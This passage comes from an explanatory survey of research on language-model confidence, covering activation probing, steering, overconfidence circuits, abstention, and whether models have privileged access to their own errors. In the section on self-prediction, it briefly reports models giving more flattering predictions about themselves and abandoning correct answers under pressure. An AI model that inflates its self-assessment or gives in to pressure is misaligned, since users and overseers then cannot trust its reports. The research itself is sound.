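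What counts as ignorance also depends on what the two answers in a pair have in common. Johnson and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model to imitate routes across a grid with a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. The demonstrators always knew where the unsafe patch was, but the model's input hid its location half the time. Both routes in a pair avoided the same patch. When the location was hidden, C was low for routes across the lake, and filtering left only routes around it. If each pair had combined routes from grids with different unsafe patches, the model would have treated the location as a matter of chance.

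That was the largest model in their experiments. They propose collecting pairs for fine-tuning large language models and are optimistic that the method will scale, but their results don't establish that it will. The values of C above 1 are a concern because the guarantees depend on calibrated predictions of pairs, which are hard to achieve even for short sentences about digits.

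## What happens inside a language model when it rates its own answer?

A language model's activations can contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does, as Cacioli's probe of Gemma 3 4B showed. Several studies from 2026 trace where that stated confidence comes from. Their results overlap considerably, but one group describes the process as sophisticated self-evaluation and another as a failure.

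### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It does this partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token. Because every token has its own activations at each layer, researchers can look for the token and layer at which a quantity first appears.

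A probe can show that activations contain information about, say, correctness, but not that the network uses it. For causal claims, researchers change the activations and watch what happens to the output:

- **Steering** adds a fixed pattern to the activations. The pattern is usually the average over high-confidence cases minus the average over low-confidence cases. If adding it raises stated confidence, activations at that place can influence the rating.
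- **Patching** damages the input and then restores the original activations at one place. If the original behavior returns, that place carries enough information to produce it.
- **Ablation** replaces the activations at one place with an average over many questions. If the behavior changes, the network was relying on that place. If nothing changes, the same information may still be available elsewhere.

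### First-order and second-order confidence

The studies borrow a distinction from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a first-order model, in which one internal signal determines both a person's choice and their confidence in it. In their second-order model, confidence comes from a separate signal, which is related to the one behind the choice but has errors of its own:

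confidence = P(choice is right | confidence signal, choice made)

Suppose a player sees one flip of the unknown coin land heads and bets on heads for the next flip. The player's first-order confidence is 82%. It can't be below 50%, because a player whose evidence favored tails would have bet on tails.

Suppose a partner sees two other flips of the same coin, both tails, and knows that the player bet on heads after seeing one flip. The partner's confidence in the bet is only 18%, which means they have detected a likely error. The bet counts as evidence because it reveals that the player saw heads. Without knowing about the bet, the partner would put the chance of heads at 11%. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own choices much as the partner judges the player's.

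According to the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence simply reflects the token probabilities that produced its answer. When many answers are possible, those probabilities can be low enough to suggest an error. But if the model picks the most probable token at each step, the probabilities always favor the tokens it chose, so they give it little basis for preferring a different answer.

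### A rating stored before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested at what point Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence rating. Their prompt contains a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then lists ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ends with "Confidence:". The model's rating begins with the next token.

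If the model computes its confidence when asked, the activations at the final colon should draw on information from the question and answer. If the model stores a rating in advance, that rating should already be present in the activations at the line break, which cannot depend on the request because the line break comes before it.

The researchers intervened at the line break, the final colon and, as a control, the token just after the line break. Besides the three methods above, they used a swap, which copies activations from one question to another.

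| Experiment | Line break | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24% of lost confidence recovered at layer 25 | Nearly all recovered, after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap | Rating moves toward the other question's, peaking at layer 26 | Same, at later layers | No effect |

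Effects at the line break are more informative than effects at the final colon, where the model outputs its rating, because both hypotheses predict effects at the colon. The effects at the line break also appear in earlier layers than those at the colon, as expected if the network stores a rating at the line break and retrieves it later.

The swap tested whether the line break stores a rating rather than the answer. When the researchers copied the line break's activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not consistently raise or lower the rating.

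Kumaran and colleagues traced the route by blocking attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt in which the model gives its rating as a single digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28. Information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

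Results from the longer prompt show that this is not the only route. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break had no effect there, probably because some of the more than one hundred tokens in between passed the information along. Preventing every later token from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings. This fell to 20% when only the line break could still attend to that token, so the line break carries much of the information but apparently not all of it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call stored confidence the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

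Their experiments also have the model reread a finished answer. The results show that the model forms a rating before anyone asks for one, but they don't show whether it does so while writing the answer.

### What the stored rating contains

The stored rating contains more information than the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarized the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the highest. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

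Interventions at the token just before the answer are also evidence against a first-order account. The model produces the first token of the answer directly from that position, so on a first-order account, changing the activations there should also change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation at that token all had no effect on the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects "sophisticated self-evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question. The evidence for a separate evaluation is good, but verbal confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71, compared with 0.75). Some of the extra 38% may therefore reflect influences on the rating that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

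The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swaps at the line break worked, but ablation there had no effect. Probes could also read confidence from the reasoning text, especially its last token, so the model probably had another source for its confidence rating.

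*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tests whether the stored signal helps a model detect its errors. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged each answer right or wrong, and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

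Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), while verbal confidence reached an AUROC of 0.737. A second-order account predicts this difference, because in that account the model's judgment of an answer depends on something other than the signal that produced it.

The line break also contained some information about which errors the model could fix. When the model replaced a wrong answer, a probe at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. This was a small improvement over the model's verbal confidence and token probabilities, which were at or near chance.

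Probes can easily read information from places in a network where it has no measurable influence on the output. After the researchers damaged the answer in the prompt, restoring the line break recovered 74% of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same signal. Probes could also predict the model's verdict at some later tokens, but restoring those tokens recovered none of the model's ability.

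### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines why stated confidence differs from accuracy. Miao and Ungar studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were right.

They then trained two linear probes. One predicts the success rate from activations recorded when the model is instructed only to give a solution. The other predicts stated confidence from activations recorded when the model is instructed to give only a rating and not to solve the problem. Each probe's weights can be treated as a direction in activation space.

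In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the accuracy direction correlated with the true success rate at r = 0.80. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Moving the activations along one direction would therefore barely change the reading along the other.

A cosine near zero between two probes is weaker evidence that they measure different things than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with different weights can also give correlated readings if the activations they use tend to rise and fall together.

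Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of directions. After they removed ten accuracy-predicting directions from the activations, a new probe could still predict stated confidence with 96% to 99% of the original power. When they instead removed ten confidence-predicting directions, 72% to 96% of the power to predict accuracy remained. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of readings was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and no higher than 0.40 in any layer. The two signals are therefore mostly separate, with some overlap.

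The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the average activation in high cases minus the average in low cases. The cosine between the two directions rose as high as +0.26 when the model only rated itself, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. At negative values, the activations associated with high stated confidence tended to be those associated with low accuracy.

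They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of engagement. But in the joint prompt they told the model to give its rating before its solution, and they took the activations at the end of that prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. So the instruction to solve the problem, or something else about the longer prompt, must be enough to produce the effect.

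### Steering stated confidence toward accuracy

Miao and Ungar use the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To build a steering pattern, they added notes to the rating prompt that pushed the model toward low or high confidence, such as an instruction to assume it was probably wrong. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings on the same questions. In Mistral, the average stated confidence on math problems was 65% without steering. Adding the pattern at a strength of 0.75 raised it to 99%, and subtracting the pattern at the same strength lowered it to 23%.

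The correction has two stages:

1. The probe predicts the model's success rate on a question, and a calibration step adjusts the prediction using held-out data.
2. In a separate run that asks only for a rating, the pattern is added at whatever strength should bring the average stated confidence to that prediction.

For example, if the probe predicts 23% for a question, Mistral gets a strong push toward low confidence. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on math problems, in percentage points, using the average of 50 ratings per question.

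| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

These are large improvements, but the accuracy information comes from a probe that researchers trained on marked answers. The steering then makes the model state the probe's figure. Miao and Ungar do not compare this with reporting the probe's output directly, which would be easier. Their result shows that the figure a model states can be controlled precisely, but it does not show that the model has learned to use its own accuracy signal.

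### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B that produce high ratings for wrong answers. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the true answer in its place. They selected cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the drop. They measured confidence as the model's average raw score for high ratings, such as 90, minus its average raw score for low ratings, such as 10.

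The signal was concentrated in a small circuit. In Qwen, the top 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. In both models, removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and most of them recurred across question sets.

A control experiment shows that the circuit responds to whether an answer is the one the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect", but the right answer is "politician". The researchers replaced the model's answer with the true answer, another wording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Over many questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the confidence measure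 by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a consistent result: stated confidence tracks whether a model later keeps its answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct.

The circuit is only part of the system that produces ratings. Zhao and colleagues also found cases where replacing a wrong answer with the correct one raised the model's confidence. The ten most influential components in those cases were entirely different, so some other part of the network may respond to whether an answer is correct.

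Steering the ten main components away from overconfidence, at the best strength for each model, reduced ECE on one set of trivia questions from 49.2 to 11.1 percentage points in Qwen and from 57.0 to 2.0 in Llama. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell less, from 28.1 to 18.8 in Qwen and from 17.1 to 7.4 in Llama. The method also worked on the trivia questions in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

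These gains support the claim that the circuit causes overconfidence, but they don't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because the same correction applies to every answer and Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the ratings afterward without changing the network, reached an ECE of 0.8 points in Llama on the same trivia set.

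### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Confidence signals can also affect what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, then got the same questions with a fifth option that let them abstain.

OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its log-probability confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. When that confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

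The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

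In a statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers accounts for 67% of the steering effect, and a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence accounts for another 26%. But Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so shifting probability away from abstaining is almost the same as abstaining less.

A related weakness is that the steering pattern may capture a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers built it from questions that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. Kumaran reports a cleaner test in the newer Gemma 4, using a pattern derived from stated confidence before any mention of abstaining. Adding that pattern still changed how often the model later abstained.

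Models can also apply a threshold that someone else sets, though not exactly. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained more often as that level rose. But it was too cautious, abstaining about half the time at a threshold of 46% on questions where its confidence was 80%.

Verbal confidence improved these predictions in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for log-probability confidence. But it was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore help explain a model's decisions even when another signal is better at identifying its errors.

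### Do the findings agree?

Kumaran and colleagues describe verbal confidence as self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar call its poor calibration "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The experiments behind these descriptions differ in almost every respect, so the two may be compatible even though they sound contradictory.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
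|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | Two models with 3 billion parameters |
| When the model rates itself | After answering | Before answering | After answering |
| Source of the steering pattern | High and low ratings on different questions | Notes that push ratings up or down | The model's own answer and a replacement |
| Main question | Where the rating comes from | Whether the rating matches accuracy | What makes ratings too high |

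The timing of a confidence estimate matters most, because an estimate made before the answer, such as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), measures something different from one made after it, such as their P(True). The rating that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break depends on the answer, so it could not have contributed to the ratings that Miao and Ungar studied, which came before the answer.

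Kumaran found that, at the position after the answer in Gemma, the direction that predicts whether the model will keep its answer is roughly at right angles to the direction that predicts correctness. Miao and Ungar found a similar separation before the answer. Kumaran's result is the closest link between their finding and the evidence that Gemma models store a rating at the position after the answer.

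Zhao and colleagues studied the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The circuit they found could add confidence after the network has retrieved a stored rating, or it could be part of the retrieval. Nobody has yet looked for both mechanisms in one model, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

The results are therefore compatible, although each description goes somewhat beyond its evidence. The rating is a self-evaluation in that the network forms it separately from the token probabilities and before being asked for it, but it only partly measures correctness. The term "readout failure" is accurate in that the activations contain information about accuracy that the stated figure leaves out. But the model as it stands may not be able to use that information, because a probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, which the model doesn't have, and some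 of what probes can read has no effect on the output.

Training offers some support for the more hopeful view. Cacioli's fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence most of the way to the level a probe had reached before training. The model may have learned to report a signal it already had, or it may have learned a new way to estimate difficulty. Repeating the patching and swap experiments before and after this training could help show which happened.

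## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider could?

Gemma's stored confidence rating comes from its own activations, but an outsider might still be able to work out everything in it. A model has privileged access to its errors only if it can predict them from information about its internal states that an observer with the same evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while others have to infer it.

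If a model has privileged access to information about its own errors, asking it about its answer can provide information that no separate checker could. Otherwise, a different model may be the best judge of its answers.

### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. A model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, and it states 90% confidence on each easy question and 30% on each hard one. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. But an outsider who can tell which questions are hard and has seen the model's past scores would give the same figures.

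Real models seem to rely partly on cues like this. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models gave higher confidence ratings on questions about famous people and things than on questions about obscure ones. An outsider could use the same cue, because recognizing that something is famous doesn't require access to the model's activations. On the obscure questions, confidence correlated only weakly with whether the model had known the fact beforehand (r = 0.134, or about 2% of the variation).

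An outsider may even be able to predict a quantity measured inside the network. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that used only the input's initial representation, before the network had processed it, did at least as well as the models. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

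*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. By this definition, someone who correctly reports their own fever after reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could have read it too.

They applied this standard to the sampling-temperature example from Section 1. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

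### Predicting one's own behavior

The standard test compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran it as follows:

1. Fine-tune model A to answer questions about its own behavior, such as "What would be the second character of your response to this prompt?"
2. Fine-tune model B on the same number and mix of questions about model A.
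3. Test both on predicting A's behavior in tasks that neither saw during fine-tuning.

If A relies only on what it learned from the examples, it should have no consistent advantage over B. Repeating the test with the roles reversed checks whether one model is simply the better predictor.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
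| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning included no questions about the model's own behavior. Yet where its behavior changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

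They suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its response, a network could internally compute the response and then read off the character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, which a network probably can't compute in one pass. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the network to represent its own states as such, which is their other condition for introspection.

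Self-simulation would help less with predicting errors, because a model can compute what it would answer but not whether the answer is true. At best, it could compute how its probability is spread across possible answers and report that as its confidence. Binder and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of how well models predict their own and each other's knowledge, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

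Even for behavior, the advantage depends on the task. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer in response to a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% compared with 74.5%).

### Fine-tuning and similarity

One objection to this test is that fine-tuning may create an ability that models do not otherwise have. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, therefore tested models without fine-tuning them for the purpose, and without letting them reason in writing before they predicted. A model had to do four things:

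- predict one of the first ten words of its own response;
- predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- identify which of five similarly worded questions had led to one of its responses;
- guess a secret word from clues that another copy of the model had written.

On average, models did better on tasks about their own behavior than other models did (p = 0.021). But none of the tasks involves judging whether an answer is right, and most models solved more than 90% of the secret-word puzzles, which left little room for differences. A model might also do better on the puzzles without any self-knowledge, because two copies of it share the same word associations, so one copy's clues may suit the other.

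This is a general problem, because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same problem. It found that models' explanations of their answers helped predict the models' later behavior, and that the predictions got worse when an explanation was replaced with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. That could reflect privileged access, or different families may reach the same answer for different reasons.

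Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure is how strongly the model favors one reply when asked which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design trained from different random starting weights.

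Across 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, a model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of similar models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that fine-tuning and uncontrolled similarity might explain Binder and colleagues' positive result. But their own test involved no fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether training can create privileged access. Their prompts were also about English rather than about the model, so a model could answer them from its knowledge of grammar without using its own probabilities.

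More recent versions of the fine-tuning test have mostly found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behavior, but the other model predicted those effects equally well after training on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and concluded that general ability mattered at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself. The 8-billion-parameter models may be too weak to show an advantage, since GPT-3.5 showed almost none in the original test.

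*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included stronger models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found little self-knowledge. Each model was given the exact test questions and asked to predict how often it would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.24 when models predicted their own behavior and 0.28 when they predicted that of "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's actual rates, at 0.35.

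Averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions, which gives outsiders an unfair advantage. In a comparison that avoids this problem, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting their behavior on the kind of question they were trained on, but the fine-tuning also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A network may be able to simulate its next word, but how often it gives in to pressure depends on many separate conversations, which no single pass through the network contains.

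### Another model's confidence

Tests of correctness address more directly whether a model knows about its own errors. When GPT-4 came out, its users could not see its token probabilities, so Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took the answers from GPT-4 and the confidence from Llama 2 70B, a weaker model. The confidence was the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own answer to the same question, even if GPT-4 had answered differently.

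| Source of confidence in GPT-4's answers | Average AUROC over 12 question sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.657 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probabilities predicted whether GPT-4's answers were correct slightly better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did. The difference was much larger for GPT-3.5, with an AUROC of 0.708 using Llama 2's probabilities and 0.515 using GPT-3.5's stated confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Llama 2 can therefore detect that a question is hard for GPT-4 even when Llama 2 can't answer it.

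This doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked privileged access, because the comparison changes the type of confidence as well as the model. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, which made it impossible to rank those answers, while Llama 2's probabilities were almost all different. On its own answers, Llama 2's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.548, compared with 0.738 for its probabilities. GPT-4's token probabilities might have beaten Llama 2's, but Shrivastava and colleagues could not test them.

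Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made a more even comparison by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. When the models were given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness more accurately, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they were given only the questions, they did about equally well. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

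However, Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well as either model. These two figures are therefore weak evidence against privileged access.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It judged answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's own P(True). The comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B was trained to judge answers and Phi-3-mini was not, but it shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a model's errors without seeing that model's record.

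Models also rely on outside evidence about themselves, even when it is false. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 26 models that process both images and text by showing them another model's record of right and wrong answers as if it were their own. For every 10 percentage points of difference between the real and false records, the models' predictions of their own accuracy moved an average of 5.4 points toward the false one.

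Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question, without having them answer it first. For each of six question sets, they also asked one representative model 20 times per question and used its share of "yes" replies as its confidence. The share of the 20 models that said "yes" was usually a better predictor of whether the representative model would be right. For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 using the group's replies and 0.630 using GPT-4o's own.

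A group can beat an individual by averaging out noise, even if the individual has some private information, so Moran and Whiting also compared models in pairs. If models have such information about themselves, then when one predicts it can answer a question and another predicts it can't, the first should be right more often. This relationship was very weak, and for most question sets it disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

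Mathematics was an exception because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and then reported the result. An outsider could do the same, so the exception does not reflect privileged access. The method may have missed weak private signals, because a single yes-or-no reply cannot express small differences in confidence.

### A small advantage on facts

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information in models' activations instead of their replies. They recorded the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each read a question, then trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally gave little or no advantage.

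But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so information in an outsider's activations about its own chances of success usually applies to the other model too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its errors consistently better than an outsider's for facts, but not for mathematics. The advantage on facts closed about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues attribute to the model retrieving facts from memory. Models memorize different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

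The signal is slight. In a version of the test on trivia questions that added a larger outsider, the reported differences imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own activations and about 0.50 for the best outsider. Selecting questions on which the models disagree exaggerates this advantage, because any information in an outsider's activations about its own success would lead to the wrong prediction about Gemma on every one of these questions. But such information would itself be a form of privileged access, so the selection affects the size of the advantage more than its existence.

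The result is therefore the best evidence so far that a language model's activations contain some private information about its errors. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

### Access in a Bayesian neural network

Software calculates a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty from its sampled weights, so the network doesn't need to learn to report it. Anyone with a copy of those weights can run the same calculation with the same amount of computation. The network therefore has no privileged access to its uncertainty under Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition.

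An observer who sees only the average prediction can't tell how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, as with the two coins. But publishing the individual predictions would solve this without requiring the network to be able to examine itself.

With exact Bayesian inference, an outsider who had the data, the prior and the design of the network could calculate the model's uncertainty without seeing its weights, because the posterior depends only on those three things. Binder and colleagues define introspection to exclude facts that a stronger model could work out from the training data, so their definition would exclude this kind of uncertainty. Any privileged access a language model has would instead concern the particular network that training produced, such as whether it happened to retain a certain fact.

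Practical approximations depend on the particular networks used, so five networks trained from different starting weights may disagree more or less than another five would. This variation is mostly sampling error and provides no extra information about the ensemble's mistakes.

A Bayesian neural network's reported disagreement is accurate by construction, but it doesn't reliably indicate error because it misses the shared mistakes described in Section 6. An outsider with answers marked right or wrong can learn where these mistakes occur, and so can know more about the errors than can be learned from the network's own uncertainty.

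## How does a model register surprise, and can it report it?

Surprise here is a mathematical measure of how unlikely an outcome was under the model's forecast, and does not imply a feeling. It can be measured only once the outcome is known, whereas a confidence estimate is made beforehand. A language model computes a probability for each token before reading it, so researchers can measure how unlikely each token was, look for a record of this in the activations, and test whether the model's statements about a text depend on that record.

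### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Suppose the forecast was for a warm morning, but you open the curtains and see snow. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) uses this example to separate two reasons for surprise. Snow was unlikely given what you expected, and it may also change how much you trust the forecast. The paper covers 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, and the two most relevant here correspond to these reasons.

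Surprisal measures how unlikely the outcome was:

S = −log₂ p(outcome)

An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of 50% has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 10% has 3.3 bits. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty from Section 2, is the average surprisal a forecaster should expect before the outcome, as Katz (2026) explains in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. Excess surprise is the surprisal S minus the entropy H. It is positive when the outcome is more surprising than the forecaster should have expected, and it averages zero if the forecast probabilities are correct.

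Bayesian surprise measures how far the outcome moves the forecaster's beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = KL(posterior ‖ prior)

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009), an observation is surprising only if it substantially changes an observer's beliefs, no matter how rare it is.

Heads on the first flip has a surprisal of 1 bit for both the fair coin and the unknown coin. Both coins also had an entropy of 1 bit beforehand, so the excess surprise is 0 in both cases. The Bayesian surprise differs. The fair coin teaches the observer nothing, so it is 0. For the unknown coin, the probabilities of the two biases move from 50–50 to 90–10, which gives

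0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.531 bits

The table adds a second flip of the unknown coin and a third coin known to land heads 90% of the time. All figures are in bits.

| Outcome | Surprisal | Entropy beforehand | Excess surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown coin, heads on the first flip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Unknown coin, a second head | 0.286 | 0.680 | −0.394 | 0.096 |
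| Unknown coin, tails after one head | 2.474 | 0.680 | 1.794 | 0.737 |
| Known 90% coin, tails | 3.322 | 0.469 | 2.853 | 0 |

Tails from the coin known to land heads 90% of the time has the highest surprisal in the table but no Bayesian surprise, because the observer already knew that one flip in ten would land tails.

The divergence depends on the order of the prior and posterior. Modirshanechi and colleagues follow an older convention that swaps the two, which would give the unknown coin's first head a score of 0.737 bits. This section uses the order that matches epistemic uncertainty, as does *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019).

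### Why the unknown coin gives 0.531 bits twice

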